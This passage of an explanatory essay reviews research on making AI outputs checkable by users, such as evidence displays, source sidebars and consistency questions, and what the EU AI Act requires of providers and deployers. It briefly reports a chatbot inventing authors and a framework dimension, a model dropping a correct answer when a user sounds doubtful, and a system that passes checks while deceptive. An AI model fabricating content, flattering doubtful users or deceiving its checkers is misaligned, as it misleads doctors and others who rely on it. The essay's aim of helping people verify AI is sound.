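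Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested this approach in 2024. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received a recommendation, but they also failed slightly more often to benefit from the AI when it was right. The result is promising, but it comes from one group of researchers, who also proposed the idea. The approach also depends on the user thinking of the right hypothesis, a weakness that more testing on the same tasks wouldn't reveal. Some melanomas, for example, have no dark pigment and look like a harmless pink spot. A doctor who doesn't think of melanoma won't ask for the evidence, whereas a classifier that flagged the spot might have saved the patient. The evidence also comes from a model, so it needs to be faithful to the photograph.

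### Sources that people can open

The obvious thing for a chatbot user to check is a source. An earlier experiment found that links helped people reject wrong answers even though most never opened one. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of showing sources. In the study, 372 Americans wrote a short argumentative essay, for example on whether the government should provide universal health care, using a chatbot that searched the web. Everyone had to exchange at least four messages with the chatbot and cite at least four sources. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the sources in a list that they had to unfold, on a card that popped up under the mouse, at the foot of each answer, or in a sidebar level with the sentence each source supported.

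The display made no significant difference to how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they found it, but it did change what they did. People with pop-up cards cited an average of 5.4 sources but opened only 1.2. Those with the folded list opened about 4.5, perhaps because people who had made the effort to unfold it were ready to read.

He and Liu used a language model to score the essays for critical thinking, including how well the writers combined sources and whether they relied on facts. As the chatbot's answers included more citations, scores rose among people with the sidebar and stayed flat or fell with most of the other displays. With few citations, the sidebar seemed to lower scores. On the study's rounded figures, scores with the sidebar overtook those with the folded list at around 18 citations, and a typical participant saw about 26 in the whole conversation.

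He and Liu conclude that the sidebar served as an external memory. That may be right, but they didn't control how many citations each person saw. People who asked more searching questions may have received more sources and also written better essays, though this wouldn't easily explain why this pattern appeared only with the sidebar. Every group had sources, and the study didn't test whether any display helped people notice a false claim, which is what a doctor reading about a dose would most need. A link to the exact line in the prescribing guide would probably help her more than 26 links to whole documents.

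### What to expect from a language model

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that language models should change what users expect from explanation. They describe asking ChatGPT to summarise one of their papers. ChatGPT invented the authors' names, which they noticed at once. It also added a third dimension, "cultural", to a framework that had only two, and the paper's first author almost missed the error.

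The model ran on the company's servers, so nobody outside the company could have inspected it to find out why. Access wouldn't have helped an ordinary user anyway. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what makes neuron 2142 respond would help a student doing homework. They want to judge explanations by *actionability*, meaning what the user can do with them, and to look for useful information around the model instead of inside it.

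The paper's claim about access is too broad now that anyone can download capable models and researchers can learn much more about their internal workings than they could in 2024. Its point about users has held up better, because a finding about a model's neurons still helps a student only if someone turns it into a warning.

One of Ehsan and Riedl's proposals is to show users what colleagues did with the system's advice, and why. In their example, a salesman quotes a price that an AI system suggested and explained, and loses the client. He would have hesitated if he had known that 65% of his colleagues had rejected its prices, or that a director had recently sold at a loss because of the pandemic. The lesion clinic could attach similar notes, such as "overruled in March on a mole like this; biopsy showed melanoma". Ehsan and Riedl report that such notes helped people in sales, cybersecurity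 and healthcare adjust their trust. However, the evidence comes from a 2021 study in which Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 people about an imagined product. It shows that the interviewees saw a use for the notes, but not that the notes improved their decisions. People may also copy colleagues who were wrong.

Another proposal is that a user who can't check a model's answer should ask it easier questions on the same subject that she can check. Before accepting a chatbot's dose for an unfamiliar drug, the doctor could ask how the body clears the drug and what the maximum daily dose is, and look both up. If the chatbot gets these wrong, she has a good reason to reject the dose. Correct replies are weaker evidence for accepting it, because a model can state the textbook facts correctly and still get the calculation wrong. Ehsan and Riedl cite research in which generating such questions made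 users better at deciding whether to trust an answer.

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers suggest that users should regularly ask AI systems for reasons, change the assumptions and point out contradictions. People already deal with each other this way. They can't inspect each other's brains, and psychologists have found that people's accounts of their own motives are often made up afterwards.

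Some of these checks work. Researchers found the contradiction about the Indian river and the Argentine salt flat by asking the same question in both directions. But Chater and Myers offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, and they concede that a system could pass every check and still be unreliable or even deceptive. An unreliable witness usually struggles to keep a false story consistent, but a language model can easily produce a fluent defence of almost anything. It may also abandon a correct answer because the user sounded doubtful. Dialogue helps most when it leads to something the user can look up.

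### Disclosures that inform nobody

A company could publish everything discussed so far without its users learning anything from it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) uses David Heald's distinction between *nominal* transparency, in which an organisation releases information, and *effective* transparency, in which someone can understand and use it. An organisation can hide a fact by releasing it among thousands of others. If the weak results on dark skin are on page 212 of the technical file, the company has disclosed them, but the doctor will probably never read them.

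Shorter documents would not answer Ananny and Crawford's objection that seeing is not knowing. A doctor can read an error table and still not know what it implies about the mole she is examining. As Murray-Rust and colleagues summarise the objection, the ideal of transparency also assumes that a system does not change while people inspect it. A model card written in January may be wrong about the version the company installs in June, so each figure needs a version number and a date. By their account, the ideal also assumes that people have power over the system they inspect. Often the system has more power over them, as when a woman learns exactly how the tax office's program works but still has to pay the tax.

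Murray-Rust and colleagues conclude that information should come with something the person can do. This is a useful test of the notices that hospitals and banks already send. "We use AI to support our decisions" fails because it gives a patient nothing to do. A hospital could instead write, "A program helped to assess your mole; you can ask for a second doctor to look at it without the program."

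The doctor's limited time conflicts with the auditor's needs, and a longer document won't resolve that. The hospital could show the doctor one warning when something about the photograph makes an error likely, let her open the error table behind it, and keep the full records for the auditor. The company selling the product shouldn't decide alone which warnings appear. Showing too many would also fail, because a doctor who sees a warning on every photograph will stop reading them.

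### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system, from the *deployer*, an organisation such as a hospital or bank that uses it. Its main transparency duties cover *high-risk* systems. Some of these are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Others are parts of products, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I.

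Article 13 covers what the provider tells the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Its instructions must state its purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. These requirements are close to the user-centred definition of transparency. The provider must also describe any features that help to explain an output, "where applicable", but the article has no general requirement that anyone be able to follow the model's internal workings.

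Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, remember that people tend to rely on machines too much, and overrule or stop the system. A doctor who sees only a label and an "accept" button could hardly do any of this.

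According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision, which a list of influential features often wouldn't do.

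In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, reported in October 2026 that only one of the expected standards had appeared.

| Duty | What it concerns | Does it apply yet? |
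|---|---|---|
| Article 13: instructions for deployers | Mainly performance, with some help in interpreting outputs | No. From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 14: human oversight | Performance, and people's control over decisions | No. Same dates as Article 13 |
| Article 86: explanation to the person affected | Decisions | Formally yes, since 2 August 2026 |
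| Article 50: telling people that they are dealing with AI or with certain AI-made content | Only the presence of AI | Yes, since 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December for marking content from older systems |

None of these duties mainly concerns mechanisms. The European Commission describes the one that most clearly applies now as a way to foster trust, but that duty requires telling people that a machine is involved, not whether the machine is right.

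The status of Article 86 is less certain than the table suggests. The amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed to December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk systems in the legal sense, and a customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Article 86 also applies only where other European law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc takes this to mean mainly the General Data Protection Regulation, which has its own rules on automated decisions.

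The patient with the dark patch gains little from any of this. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, which doesn't include ordinary lesion classifiers, so any right he has to an explanation must come from medical law. As a medical device that needs outside approval, the classifier would come under Article 13 only in August 2028. Before then, the Commission may also limit the requirement where medical-device law already gives equal protection. If the company starts selling the classifier before August 2028, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Without waiting for the law, the hospital buyer can make the tested accuracy, the results for each group and the known causes of error a condition of the contract.
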